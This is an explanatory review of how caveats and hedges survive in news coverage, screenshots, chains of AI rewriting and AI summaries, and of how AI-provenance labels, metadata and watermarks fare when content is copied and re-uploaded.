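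Adams and colleagues first compared the stories by what the published releases contained. A statement about causation appeared in 20% of stories when the release had one and in under 1% when it didn't. Headlines matched the evidence in 60% of stories when the release's headline did and in 32% when it didn't. For main claims, the figures were 67% and 39%.

Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared the stories by random assignment instead. A statement about causation appeared in 15% of stories where they had tried to add one and in 10% of the others, and main claims matched the evidence in 62% and 60% of stories. Neither difference was statistically significant. Only the difference for headlines remained significant, at 56% against 52%.

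The assignment made so little difference because it barely changed what journalists received. Many press officers in every group had already written carefully, and they turned down about four in ten of the suggested statements. The researchers estimate that 40% of releases meant to have a statement were published with one, compared with 17% of the others. If including a statement in a release causes 20% of stories to carry one, this 23-point difference should produce a gap of about 4.6 points in the news. The observed gap was five points. The randomised result is therefore roughly what a true 20% effect would produce, but it is also compatible with no effect, and the larger figures are only correlations.

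The correlation is fairly convincing for separate caveats. Journalists read press releases before they write, and they almost never included a statement about causation unless the release had one, so the statements in those 20% of stories very probably came from the releases. The correlation is less convincing for cautious wording, which journalists often used without prompting.

The 67% for main claims includes bold claims about experiments, which also count as "matching", so it doesn't measure how often hedges survive. Observational studies give a better measure, because a claim about one of them matches the evidence only if it is cautious. The table gives the results for those studies, along with figures from an earlier paper by an overlapping team, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues. That paper, *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016),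 combined 996 press releases and 1,250 news stories.

| What the news story contained | When the release had it | When the release did not | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious main claim | 64% | 34% | Adams and colleagues |
| Cautious headline | 56% | 23% | Adams and colleagues |
| Explicit caveat about cause and effect | 20% | 1% | Adams and colleagues |
| Any caveat about a causal claim | 46% | 10% | Sumner and colleagues |
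| Any caveat about health advice | 47% | 8.5% | Sumner and colleagues |

In the trial, cautious wording in the main claim survived about three times as often as a separate caveat, but the comparison isn't exact. Journalists who replaced "may" with "linked to" still counted as keeping the hedge, and some of the 64% of stories with cautious claims would have been cautious anyway. The separate caveat also had an advantage, because it counted wherever it appeared in the story, yet four in five stories had none.

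The gap between 20% and 46% probably comes mostly from the definitions. Sumner and colleagues counted any qualification, such as a call for more research, while Adams and colleagues required the story to address cause and effect. But Sumner and colleagues also raised a more worrying possibility, that journalists might start to ignore caveats if they became common. In their sample, only 14% of press releases on correlational research had a caveat. By the end of the later trial, about half of those on observational studies had one, and the survival rate was lower. Two studies with different definitions can't settle whether that happens, but it matters for chatbots, which add a referral to a doctor to most of their medical answers.

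Adams and colleagues expect caveats to survive more often when they are quoted, but most of the statements in the trial were outside quotation marks. In The Conversation, they give the example of MailOnline, which quoted a press release to tell readers that a study of smoking and drinking was observational and couldn't show which habit had affected the other.

Caution is sometimes lost before a journalist sees the text. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared press releases from 20 leading British universities with the papers behind them. Of the releases on correlational research, 33% contained a stronger causal claim than the paper did. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the resulting news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. Journalists seem to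 have added less of the exaggeration than people usually suppose.

There is also no sign that caveats discourage journalists from covering a story. In the trial, 66% of releases with a statement about causation got news coverage, compared with 52% of those without one. This is another correlation, but it gives press officers little reason to leave the caveat out.

### Whether news stories identify preprints

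A preprint is a research paper that its authors put online before other scientists have reviewed it. A news story's note that the study is unreviewed is an attached caveat. SFU's *About half of media stories fail to label "preprint" COVID-19 research* (2021) describes a study by researchers at Simon Fraser University in Canada and elsewhere. They examined more than 500 mentions of 100 preprints in early 2020, and only about half of the stories accurately presented the research as a preprint or unverified.

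How often caveats survive varies between countries. In *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, van Schalkwyk and Dudek (2022) found 80 articles by South African journalists that discussed 114 preprints in the first half of 2020. In 59% of cases, the article did not indicate that the findings were provisional. They compare this with 42.5% in a study of outlets in English-speaking countries and about 27% in a study of Brazilian news.

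In a further 24% of the South African cases, the journalist wrote "preprint" or "not peer reviewed" but didn't explain it. A survival rate would count these caveats as present, though most readers may have learned little from them. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked students and members of the American public what "preprint" means in a news article. Fewer than one in five of about 1,700 answers were technically accurate, and among the general public only about one in ten were. Some participants had just read an article that explained the term, which helped the students but not the general public.

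These news studies describe an unusual period. *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (2024) reports that journalists' use of preprints fell sharply after the pandemic. Journalists who still report on preprints may handle them differently.

### Sharing without reading

Many people who share a news story on social media haven't opened it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links from 2017 to 2020 and found that about 75% of forwarded links were shared without a click. Some of those people may have read the article elsewhere, but many must have seen only the headline and a short preview, so a caveat further down the page could not have affected their decision to share.

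A rough calculation shows how many more sharers could see a hedge in the headline than a separate caveat. Suppose the trial's figures for observational studies and the Facebook figure both apply to a set of health stories. A separate caveat in the press release reaches 20% of the stories, and a quarter of sharers open the stories they share, so only about 5% of sharers could see the caveat. A hedge in the release's headline survives into 56% of the news headlines, where everyone who shares the story can see it. The true gap may be smaller, because extreme and partisan political content had more shares without clicks, and health news may have fewer.

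The first person to share a chatbot answer is usually the user who asked for it, and has probably read at least part of it. But the people who forward that excerpt are in much the same position as the Facebook users, except that they often have no link to open.

### Screenshots

People often share posts as screenshots, and most of their reasons have nothing to do with caveats. *Why People Share Social Media Screenshots* (Zaki, Nelson and Weigle, 2026) describes several. Facebook shows little more than the address when someone links to a post on X (formerly Twitter), so a picture of the post is more useful. Users also take screenshots to keep evidence of a post its author might delete, to combine several posts, to highlight a particular line, or to avoid giving the original author more views. A chatbot's answer first appears in a private conversation, and a screenshot is often the easiest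 way to show it to anyone else.

The paper discusses examples and doesn't measure how often context disappears, but it shows how the loss can build up. In one case, someone posted a screenshot of a tweet on Instagram, and a fan account then posted a screenshot of the Instagram post on Facebook. If anyone in such a chain crops out a caveat, everyone further down gets the cropped version and can't scroll up to find what is missing.

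Some screenshots leave out context that serves as an unwritten caveat. In July 2024, during a global Microsoft outage, a fake tweet appearing to come from Southwest Airlines went viral. Readers who had followed the discussion of the airline's outdated computers could recognise it as satire, but others might have taken it as genuine.

A user's prompt often explains why a chatbot's answer reads as it does. If somebody asks for the most persuasive case against a vaccine, or for a parody of a doctor, the model may have no reason to add a caveat, because the user knows what they asked for. But if someone crops out the prompt, the same text can look like the chatbot's honest advice.

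A screenshot is also weak evidence of what the original contained. Zaki and colleagues describe a fabricated tweet in which a Florida doctor appeared to write that she wouldn't regret her COVID-19 vaccination even if it killed her. The tweet led to significant online harassment of the doctor. People can fake or edit a chatbot's answer just as easily, so a screenshot with no warning doesn't prove the model gave none.

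### Warnings and notes added by platforms

A warning that a platform adds to a post usually works only on that platform. In *Twitter flagged Donald Trump’s tweets with election misinformation*, Sanderson, Brown and colleagues (2021) studied Trump's tweets from November 2020 to early January 2021. Twitter put warning labels on some of them and blocked people from retweeting, liking or replying to others. The blocking stopped those tweets from spreading further on Twitter, but the same messages appeared on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit more often than messages that Twitter had only labelled or left alone. On Reddit, they appeared on pages with more than five times as many followers.

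The blocking may not have caused this, since Twitter probably blocked the messages that were most likely to spread anyway. Sanderson and colleagues' results show that a flagged message can reach a large audience outside the platform that flagged it. They measured how often the messages appeared elsewhere and how large their audiences were, but not how many copies still showed Twitter's warning.

Community Notes are more likely to stay with a post when it is copied. Volunteers write these short notes about misleading posts, and a note appears only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it as helpful. According to Meta's *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, a note on a Facebook, Instagram or Threads post also shows on reshares of that post. Meta can also add the note to identical or nearly identical posts if enough contributors agree.

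This matching works only within the same app, so a screenshot reposted from Facebook to Threads loses the note. Contributors can't attach notes to private posts or messages, and only users in the United States can currently see published notes. Someone who receives the screenshot in a group chat therefore won't see a note, even if the original post has one.

X has a similar system for images, with similar gaps. According to Popular Science's *Twitter turns to Community Notes to factcheck images*, a note about a picture can appear on every post where the software finds that picture, but the company set the matching to "err on the side of precision" and warned that it would miss some copies. When ProPublica reviewed 2,000 posts containing debunked claims about the Israel–Hamas war, about 80% had no note. Some images and videos had a note in one post but not in another. Most of the posts without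 notes lacked them because the claim had never been given a note, not because a note was lost in reposting, since more than 80 of the 200 claims behind the posts never got a note anywhere.

### What a study of chatbot excerpts would need

No published study seems to have measured how often caveats survive in screenshots or quotations of chatbot answers. The figures from journalism are a poor substitute because journalists rewrite what they receive. A hedge inside a copied sentence should survive more often than the 64% in news stories. A separate disclaimer may well survive less often than 20% because ordinary users have no professional reason to include it.

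To measure how often disclaimers survive in screenshots on social media, researchers need to see the original answers, because many never had a disclaimer. Flathers and colleagues found disclaimers in only 11% of the mental-health answers they tested. If researchers collected 1,000 screenshots of such answers, and 110 came from answers with a disclaimer but only 22 still showed it, the survival rate would be 20%. Researchers who couldn't see the original answers would know only that 22 of 1,000 screenshots had a disclaimer, and might conclude that people crop out almost all of them.

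A good field study would need the full conversations. Volunteers could donate their chatbot histories and whatever they had shared from them, including in private messages, where much of the sharing probably happens. Researchers would record the type and position of each caveat in the original, then look for it in each excerpt. They would also need to know how many people saw each copy.

An experiment would better test where a caveat should go. Participants could read a chatbot's answer with the caveat inside the key sentence, just after it or at the end, and then send the useful part to a friend however they liked. The researchers would control every answer, whereas the press release trial was weakened because press officers could reject the changes. Other people could then rate how certain the claims in the excerpts seemed, because a caveat can survive in a form too vague to help. The survival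 rates would probably be somewhat too high, since people who know they are in a study may crop more carefully than they would during an online argument.

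## What happens to hedges when another AI rewrites the text?

An AI system that shortens or summarizes a text can turn a "may" into an "is" without anybody choosing to remove the hedge. Someone might ask a chatbot to shorten a report for an email, or read a search engine's summary of an article and never open the article. Unlike a person who quotes a chatbot's answer directly, they often can't see which words were left out, so they may pass the text on without knowing that the original was more cautious.

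### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, studied what they call certainty distortion, the share of rewritten texts that express more or less certainty than their source. If c stands for the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1, the change in each text is:

change = c(rewrite) − c(source)

A positive change means the rewrite sounds more certain, which is called certainty inflation, and a negative change means it sounds more tentative. The measure doesn't account for whether the claim is true.

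The researchers had a model, GPT-5.4 mini, compare the two texts without telling it which was the original. They chose this over scoring c directly because earlier software that rated one text at a time tended to miss small differences. The model picked from five answers, ranging from the first text being clearly more confident to the second being clearly more confident. It judged each pair twice, in both orders, because AI judges sometimes favour a text for its position. If the two verdicts picked different texts as more confident, the pair counted as unchanged.

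To check the judge model, the researchers had 129 people rate 240 of the pairs. Agreement among these people was weak, about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's verdicts correlated at 0.47 with the average human rating, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual, so the model did at least as well as one person on a task that people find hard. Its verdict on any single sentence isn't very reliable, but averages over hundreds of sentences should be more so.

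### What a single rewrite does

Belem and colleagues gave five models 397 sentences from scientific papers and 800 from chest X-ray reports. The models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as a New York Times journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The table shows how often the certainty changed and the ratio of increases to decreases.

| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Increases per decrease, science | Increases per decrease, X-ray |
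|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. According to one scientific sentence, for example, "the happiness response to having a child may be strongest" the first time. Gemini's paraphrase replaced "may be" with "is": "the happiness associated with parenthood is strongest during the first experience".

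The 75% figure includes slight changes. When Belem and colleagues counted only clear changes, the rate for news rewriting fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%, depending on the model. Four of the five models still made more clear increases than clear decreases. So a single rewrite usually shifts the tone a little and only occasionally turns a tentative claim into a definite one.

When rewriting scientific sentences, four of the five models raised the certainty of 50% to 75% of the least certain ones and lowered it in 20% to 50% of the most certain ones. Some of this is unavoidable because heavily hedged sentences have more room to gain certainty than flat statements do. But that alone should produce roughly equal changes in both directions, and the increases were larger.

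The news task probably did more damage because of the style it called for. Where a paper's authors wrote that their studies "provide evidence" for a treatment, Claude and Gemini wrote that scientists or researchers "have discovered" it. GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the authors' verbs. Human journalists also exaggerate, but when the researchers ran the same judge on published news versions of these findings, it detected a change in only 23.9%. The comparison is rough because the journalists worked under different conditions and may have had more context, but it makes it unlikely that the models were just reproducing the average habits of science reporters.

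Shortening explains part of the inflation in certainty, because hedges are easy to drop, but it can't explain all of it. Even when a news rewrite was within one word of the original's length, several models raised the certainty in roughly 45% to 55% of cases.

Larger models did not reliably preserve certainty better than smaller ones. On the news task, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, clearly fewer than the smaller Haiku, but GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 15.1% of the news rewrites, so it must have lowered it in about 31%, but it mostly raised certainty when it paraphrased X-ray reports. Rewriting often raises certainty, but this depends on the model and the task. These tests date from March to May 2026.

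### Asking the model to be careful

One remedy is to tell the model to keep the hedges. Belem and colleagues added three instructions in turn: preserve the meaning, do not hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, the average distortion rate for scientific sentences fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news rewrites.

Rewrites raised certainty more often than they lowered it until the third instruction, about certainty, was added, which made the two about equally common. Even then, around four in ten rewrites changed the certainty. Among the paraphrases, the share with inflated certainty fell from 26.7% to 24.6% with the first two instructions, and to 19.4% with all three. That is a useful gain from three short sentences, which a company could build into its summarising tool so that users don't have to think of them. Readers still couldn't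 assume that any particular hedge, or lack of one, came from the source.

A vaguer request for accuracy can backfire. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, asked ten models to summarise scientific papers, sometimes with an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies. The instruction nearly doubled the odds that a summary would state a broader conclusion, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with it. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have made it more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one, but they did not test this.

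The two studies also had conflicting results on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Peters and Chin-Yee found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower at a temperature of zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more distortion at zero than at their usual setting of 1, and most of the extra distortion was inflation. They tested different models and measured different things, so neither result supports a general rule. Many chatbot apps also don't let users change the temperature.

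### When one rewrite feeds the next

A text can go through several models before a person reads it. To imitate this, Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output up to five times. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first paraphrase. In the X-ray reports, the share of sentences made more certain kept growing. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share it made less certain stayed roughly flat.

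If each paraphrase had an independent 20% chance of inflating a sentence, and nothing ever reversed it, 67% of sentences (1 − 0.8⁵) would be inflated after five rounds. The observed share was 40%, so later rewrites did less damage than the first, though they still did some. In one report, a sentence about fluid around the lungs went from "could be" to "may be present" and finally to "are present". Each change looks small, and someone who compared only consecutive versions might well approve them all.

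The X-ray reports may have kept drifting because they had more hedges to lose. They contained 4.84 hedges per 100 words, compared with 1.54 in the scientific sentences. The researchers present this only as a possible explanation, since the two sets of texts differ in many other ways.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, ran much longer chains, in which one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, relayed a message 100 times. At each relay, the model received only the previous message and an instruction to "share the important parts" with the next AI agent. One experiment started with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate its libraries and tracked 26 details through 100 separate chains. On average, 8.8 details survived, mostly because the text shrank to about 50 words. Asking the model to rewrite the last message for a human reader recovered almost none of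 the lost details.

The hedges had a half-life of one relay, meaning half were gone after a single step, while the city's name survived every chain. This comparison comes from one article with one tracked place name and two tracked hedges. One hedge was a critic's remark that the budget was "likely to increase". The other, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", hardly counts as a hedge, because it reports what she said and doesn't make any claim less certain. The instruction also invited the model to leave things out, so the half-life applies to summarising more than to careful paraphrasing.

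One of the final texts lost information that a count of hedges would miss. In the original article, a councilman who had voted against the project called its timeline unrealistic and predicted cost overruns, citing an earlier parks project that went 40% over budget. In the relayed version, the library project itself faces "a high probability of schedule delays" and possible overruns of up to 40%. This version still hedges by calling the overruns "potential", but it omits that these were an opponent's views and that the 40% came from a different project, which were both good reasons for caution.

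### Do models always make claims sound more certain?

In a second experiment by Ghafouri and Ferrara, AI rewriting seems to have moved texts toward a moderate level of certainty rather than mainly inflating it. They wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, ranging from extremely hedged to absurdly confident. The texts' assertiveness, on a scale from 0 to 10, started between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 relays, all ten had converged near 4.4. The most hedged texts gained up to 1.78 points, while the confident ones lost between 1.29 and 2.60.

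Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in the starting texts. The most confident sweetener texts use phrases like "irrefutable fact" and "biological certainty", which almost any sensible rewrite would tone down. Published scientific sentences and X-ray reports seldom go that far, so Belem and colleagues had fewer extreme claims for the models to moderate. In their study, too, there was some movement towards the middle, as the models lowered the certainty of many confident sentences. They also counted how often certainty changed, whereas Ghafouri and Ferrara averaged how far it moved, so a few large decreases could outweigh many small increases only in the average.

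In both studies, hedged sentences usually became more confident when an AI rewrote them. A model that also tones down overstated claims may leave the text's overall level of certainty about right, but this is little help to someone who reads only a single drug claim that has lost its hedge.

Readers seem to like the moderate tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people two sweetener texts, either in their original form or after 100 relays. On a seven-point scale, the hedged text's credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 after relaying, and the confident text's rose from 3.42 to 4.31. Readers also found the level of confidence in the relayed versions more appropriate.

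People may have been right to prefer the relayed versions, because the original hedged text was so cautious that it was hard to read and the original confident one was ridiculous. Their preference therefore doesn't show that AI rewriting fools people. More worryingly, the model kept a hedge when it rewrote the hedged text but made the evidence behind it sound better. The new version opens with "Recent research suggests", although the original mentions only "some scattered observations".

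### Hedges that change style

Summaries of speech show a similar change. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) compared the full transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos with AI summaries of them. The study separated formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily", from conversational ones, such as "maybe", "I feel that" and "I wonder". Conversational hedges fell from about 46 per 1,000 words in the transcripts to nine in the summaries, while formal hedges rose slightly, to about five.

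The summaries contained fewer hedges, but also fewer words expressing certainty and less emotional and social language. Institutional and technical terms took up a larger share of the text. Rambling speech, with its frequent wondering aloud, became measured, professional prose. Some of the lost hedges were probably verbal habits, but hesitation can also warn listeners that a speaker isn't an expert, and the summary's tone suggests expertise instead.

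Losing these cues may have misled another AI system. Wake and colleagues asked a Japanese language model to decide whether each video was medically sound or false. It accepted only one of the 64 false videos as sound when it read the full transcripts, but 32 when it read the summaries. It also accepted more of the ten sound videos when it read the summaries, wrongly rejecting two, compared with six when it read the full transcripts. One author did all the labelling, and a small, older model wrote the summaries, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current systems.

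### Caveats without a hedge word

Details of who was studied, for how long and with what result can also limit a claim. They are caveats under the broad definition because they show readers where to stop applying the finding. One paper reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at either of two weekly doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people already receiving certain treatments or none. Llama's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary omits the doses, the time limit and the comparison with a placebo, and it goes further on safety than the paper's stated conclusion.

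Peters and Chin-Yee checked 4,900 AI summaries for conclusions broader than those in the source text. They counted three changes: dropping the limits on whom or what a finding covers, moving a result from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 already stated a broad conclusion. When the models were simply asked to summarize these abstracts, the number of summaries with a broad conclusion was 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 46 for DeepSeek, 65 for ChatGPT-4o and 89 for Llama 3.3. Across all the prompts, the last three models added broad conclusions in 26% to 73% of cases.

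These rates include some mild changes. A summary counts as broader if it says coffee "does not" increase one kind of irregular heartbeat where the paper said it "did not", and few readers would notice the difference. The comparison with human experts is stronger evidence. When three AI models summarized full medical articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times those for *NEJM Journal Watch* summaries of the same articles. But specialists write the *Journal Watch* summaries for doctors, and a university press office might draw broad conclusions more often than they do.

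Peters and Chin-Yee also noticed that the broader claims often contained hedges such as "suggests" or "may". So a summary can keep a hedge but lose the caveat that matters. If a trial covered only teenagers for six months, "The drug may help people with diabetes" sounds careful, but an older patient couldn't tell from it that the trial included nobody their age.

The good results for Claude don't settle which model is safest. In the newer study by Belem and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 was among the worst at rewriting science as news. When it paraphrased or summarised whole abstracts, it raised the certainty of claims 11 times as often as it lowered it, the highest ratio of the five models. The two studies tested different versions of Claude and measured different kinds of change, so a model may keep a finding's limits fairly well and still make the finding sound more certain. The results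 for whole abstracts are less certain because nobody has checked the version of the AI judge used for them against human ratings.

### Which caveats last longest

Caveats survive best when the software copies sentences instead of rewriting them. Wake and colleagues also tested a tool that extracted medical sentences word for word, and it didn't significantly change the rate of either kind of hedge. But it missed 653 of the 845 relevant sentences in a sample of eight videos. Such a tool keeps any hedge inside a sentence it selects, but may leave out a warning in the next sentence.

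When a model rewrites text, formal hedges seem to last longer than conversational ones, though the model has sometimes added them itself. Summaries often drop limits on who or what a finding covers, even when those limits are precise. In the library article, sums of money and other quantities lasted well, but percentages usually disappeared within three relays, so expressing a caveat in numbers doesn't guarantee that it will survive.

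Uncertainty may last longest when it is the subject of the text. Ghafouri and Ferrara relayed a balanced discussion of data privacy that explicitly said every approach involves trade-offs. After 100 relays, 59% of the final texts still acknowledged this, although on average fewer than one of the three original viewpoints remained. The relayed version of the hedged sweetener text also still called the effect on weight inconclusive. This suggests that "nobody yet knows whether sweeteners help with weight loss" would survive better than "sweeteners may help with weight loss", because removing the uncertainty from the first sentence would remove its main point. None of these four studies compared the two forms directly, and none tracked what happens to a separate disclaimer such as "this is not medical advice".

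## Do AI labels, watermarks and metadata survive screenshots and re-uploading?

A photograph has no equivalent of the word "may", so the caveats on AI pictures and videos are mostly marks showing that AI made or altered them. Companies use platform labels, visible watermarks, provenance metadata and invisible watermarks. These give people less information than a good hedge or warning does, because they show where the content came from but not whether it is true. Viewers also can't see metadata or invisible watermarks unless software displays them, so these marks can survive in every copy of a picture without protecting anyone.

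### What happens to each kind of mark

A social network stores its AI label with the post, not in the picture file, and shows it beside the picture whenever someone views the post. Anyone who saves the picture gets the file without the label. If they upload it elsewhere, the next platform has to work out again that AI made it, either from what the uploader declares or from marks in the file.

A visible watermark is part of the picture, so it survives screenshots and re-uploads, and people can read it without software. But a small crop can cut off a mark in the corner, and people often remove visible watermarks altogether. Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since discontinued, moved its logo around the frame during each clip, which made cropping less effective.

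Provenance metadata can hold much more detail. A record made under the C2PA standard, also called Content Credentials, can show which tool made a file, when, and what later edits changed. A digital signature lets software check whether anyone has tampered with the record, but it can't stop people from discarding it. A screenshot discards it automatically, because the phone copies only the colours on its screen into a new file. Re-uploading often has the same result, since platforms commonly convert uploads into smaller files and may not copy the metadata.

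An invisible watermark such as SynthID avoids this problem because it is a faint pattern in the pixels, so a screenshot copies it along with the picture. Cropping and compression can still weaken it, since a tight crop leaves fewer pixels to examine and compression discards fine differences in colour. OpenAI says heavy cropping or compression can make a watermark undetectable, but its help page gives no survival rates for images, so it is hard to know how tight a crop has to be to do this.

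OpenAI has put both C2PA metadata and SynthID watermarks into its images since May 2026, when it announced the change in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The metadata carries more information, but the watermark lasts longer and is likely to be the only one left after a screenshot.

### What platforms do with the marks

Platforms can read a file's metadata when someone uploads it and use it to show viewers a label, but they often haven't. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted one Sora video containing C2PA metadata to eight platforms, using the default settings. All eight removed the metadata from the posted clip, and only YouTube told viewers that anything was unusual. Its notice, "Altered or synthetic content", didn't mention AI and was in the video's description, where viewers had to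 click to see it.

In October 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content by publishing 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos made with its own AI tool but none made with other companies' tools, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators.

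In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The table combines Indicator's results with an analysis of the causes by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

| Platform | Share labelled | Recognised | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | All content from Google and OpenAI | Meta's |
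| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's | Google's |
| YouTube | About half | All of OpenAI's | Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | – | Meta's |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | Some of Meta's | Apparently Google's and OpenAI's |

Many of the failures came from incompatible metadata formats. Google and OpenAI used the C2PA format to record that a file was AI-generated, while Meta used IPTC's older photo metadata format. LinkedIn read C2PA but not the IPTC format, and Instagram seemed to do the reverse. Pinterest read both, but it couldn't interpret the more complex version of C2PA that Google used. LinkedIn and Pinterest, the two best platforms, therefore each recognised two of the three generators and scored 67%. IPTC recommends that AI companies write the information in both formats, which would take little effort.

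Indicator also found that whether a picture was labelled could depend on the device used to upload it. None of these failures required cropping or a screenshot. A screenshot doesn't carry the original picture's metadata, so a platform that relies on metadata should label almost no screenshots of the same pictures unless it also checks for watermarks or the uploader discloses that they are AI-generated.

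### Can readers check for the marks themselves?

Someone who doubts a video might ask a chatbot about it. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) tested this for NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. They gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok 20 Sora videos that promoted false claims, each with and without its visible watermark. For each version, they asked both "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", so each chatbot gave 40 answers with the watermark and 40 without.

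Without the watermark, Grok failed to identify the video as AI-generated in 95% of its 40 answers, ChatGPT in 92.5% and Gemini in 77.5%, counting a few refusals to answer as failures. With the watermark, Grok failed 30% of the time, ChatGPT 7.5% and Gemini never. In most tests the chatbots cited the visible watermark as evidence, so they were largely relying on it. Grok still attributed one watermarked video to "Sora News", a broadcaster that doesn't exist.

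The chatbots rarely said that they couldn't detect AI video. ChatGPT did so in 2.5% of tests, Gemini in 10% and Grok in 13%. The test used no genuine videos, so it can't show how often the chatbots would have called a real one fake. Models have improved since January 2026, but even a better model can't read an invisible watermark without access to the right detector. Google says Gemini can check Google's images for its SynthID watermark, and Gemini's results suggest that this access matters. It correctly identified all five images from Google's generator after Chomnalez and Marchl had removed the visible mark, though five images is a very small sample.

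Dedicated detectors should be a better choice, but many companies had none in August 2026, when new laws in California and the European Union began to require them. Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS audited 13 companies, as reported in Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*. Seven had no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

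A reader who finds a picture in a group chat also has to guess which company's detector to try. OpenAI's public tool checks for marks from OpenAI's products, so a negative result doesn't rule out another company's generator. The picture may also have come from OpenAI's products and lost its marks. Few people are likely to upload a picture to several websites before forwarding it, so these tools will probably help journalists and fact-checkers more than ordinary readers.

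### Why a short quotation is hard to trace

A sentence in a chat window has nowhere to store metadata, so a text watermark has to be in the choice of words. Language models write one token at a time, and at many points several tokens would do equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence beginning "The weather today was cold and", where the next word could be "overcast" or "grey". Normally a random number settles the choice. A watermarking system bases the randomness on a secret key and the preceding words, which leaves a pattern that readers can't see but a detector with the key can test for.

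*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) describes an earlier method, whose statistics are the easiest to follow. At each step, the system labels some of the possible tokens "green" and makes the model more likely to choose them. The detector then counts the green tokens in the text. In one example, a human-written passage would be expected to contain about nine green tokens, but the watermarked passage had 28.

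That example has an unusually strong signal. Suppose instead that half of all tokens are green and the watermark raises the model's use of them to 60%. In a text of T tokens, the watermark adds 0.1T green tokens on average. The number in human text also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5√T. The strength of the signal is the first figure divided by the second:

signal = 0.1T ÷ 0.5√T = 0.2√T

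Making the text four times as long therefore doubles the signal. A watermarked quotation of 25 tokens would have 15 green ones on average, compared with 12.5 in a human-written quotation. But about a fifth of human-written quotations that short would have 15 or more by chance, so a count of 15 is weak evidence of a watermark. In 400 tokens, the averages would be 240 and 200, and a human-written text would almost never reach 240.

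In this invented example, a detector that wrongly flags at most 1% of human texts would catch about 7% of 25-token quotations, 30% of 100-token quotations and 95% of 400-token quotations. *Provable Robust Watermarking for AI-Generated Text* proves more generally, for a related method, that the chances of flagging human text and of missing watermarked text both fall exponentially as the text gets longer and more varied.

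OpenAI's figures suggest that detection is difficult even before anyone excerpts the text. Its textGrain system watermarks what ChatGPT writes for users in the EU. OpenAI tested it with 500 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages, with the detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. The detection rate ranged from 42.2% in Romanian to 69.0% in Spanish, although OpenAI could raise the rates that were below 60% by strengthening the watermark. If 100 of 1,000 Spanish texts came from ChatGPT, this detector would flag about 69 of those 100 and wrongly flag about nine of the other 900.

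Whether a text watermark can be detected depends on the type of content as well as its length. Anthropic notes that only "Mathematica" can correctly follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", so the model has no choice of words in which to hide a pattern. A drug's name and dose leave similarly little choice. The short factual sentence that someone is most likely to copy from a chatbot's medical answer is therefore among the hardest to trace.

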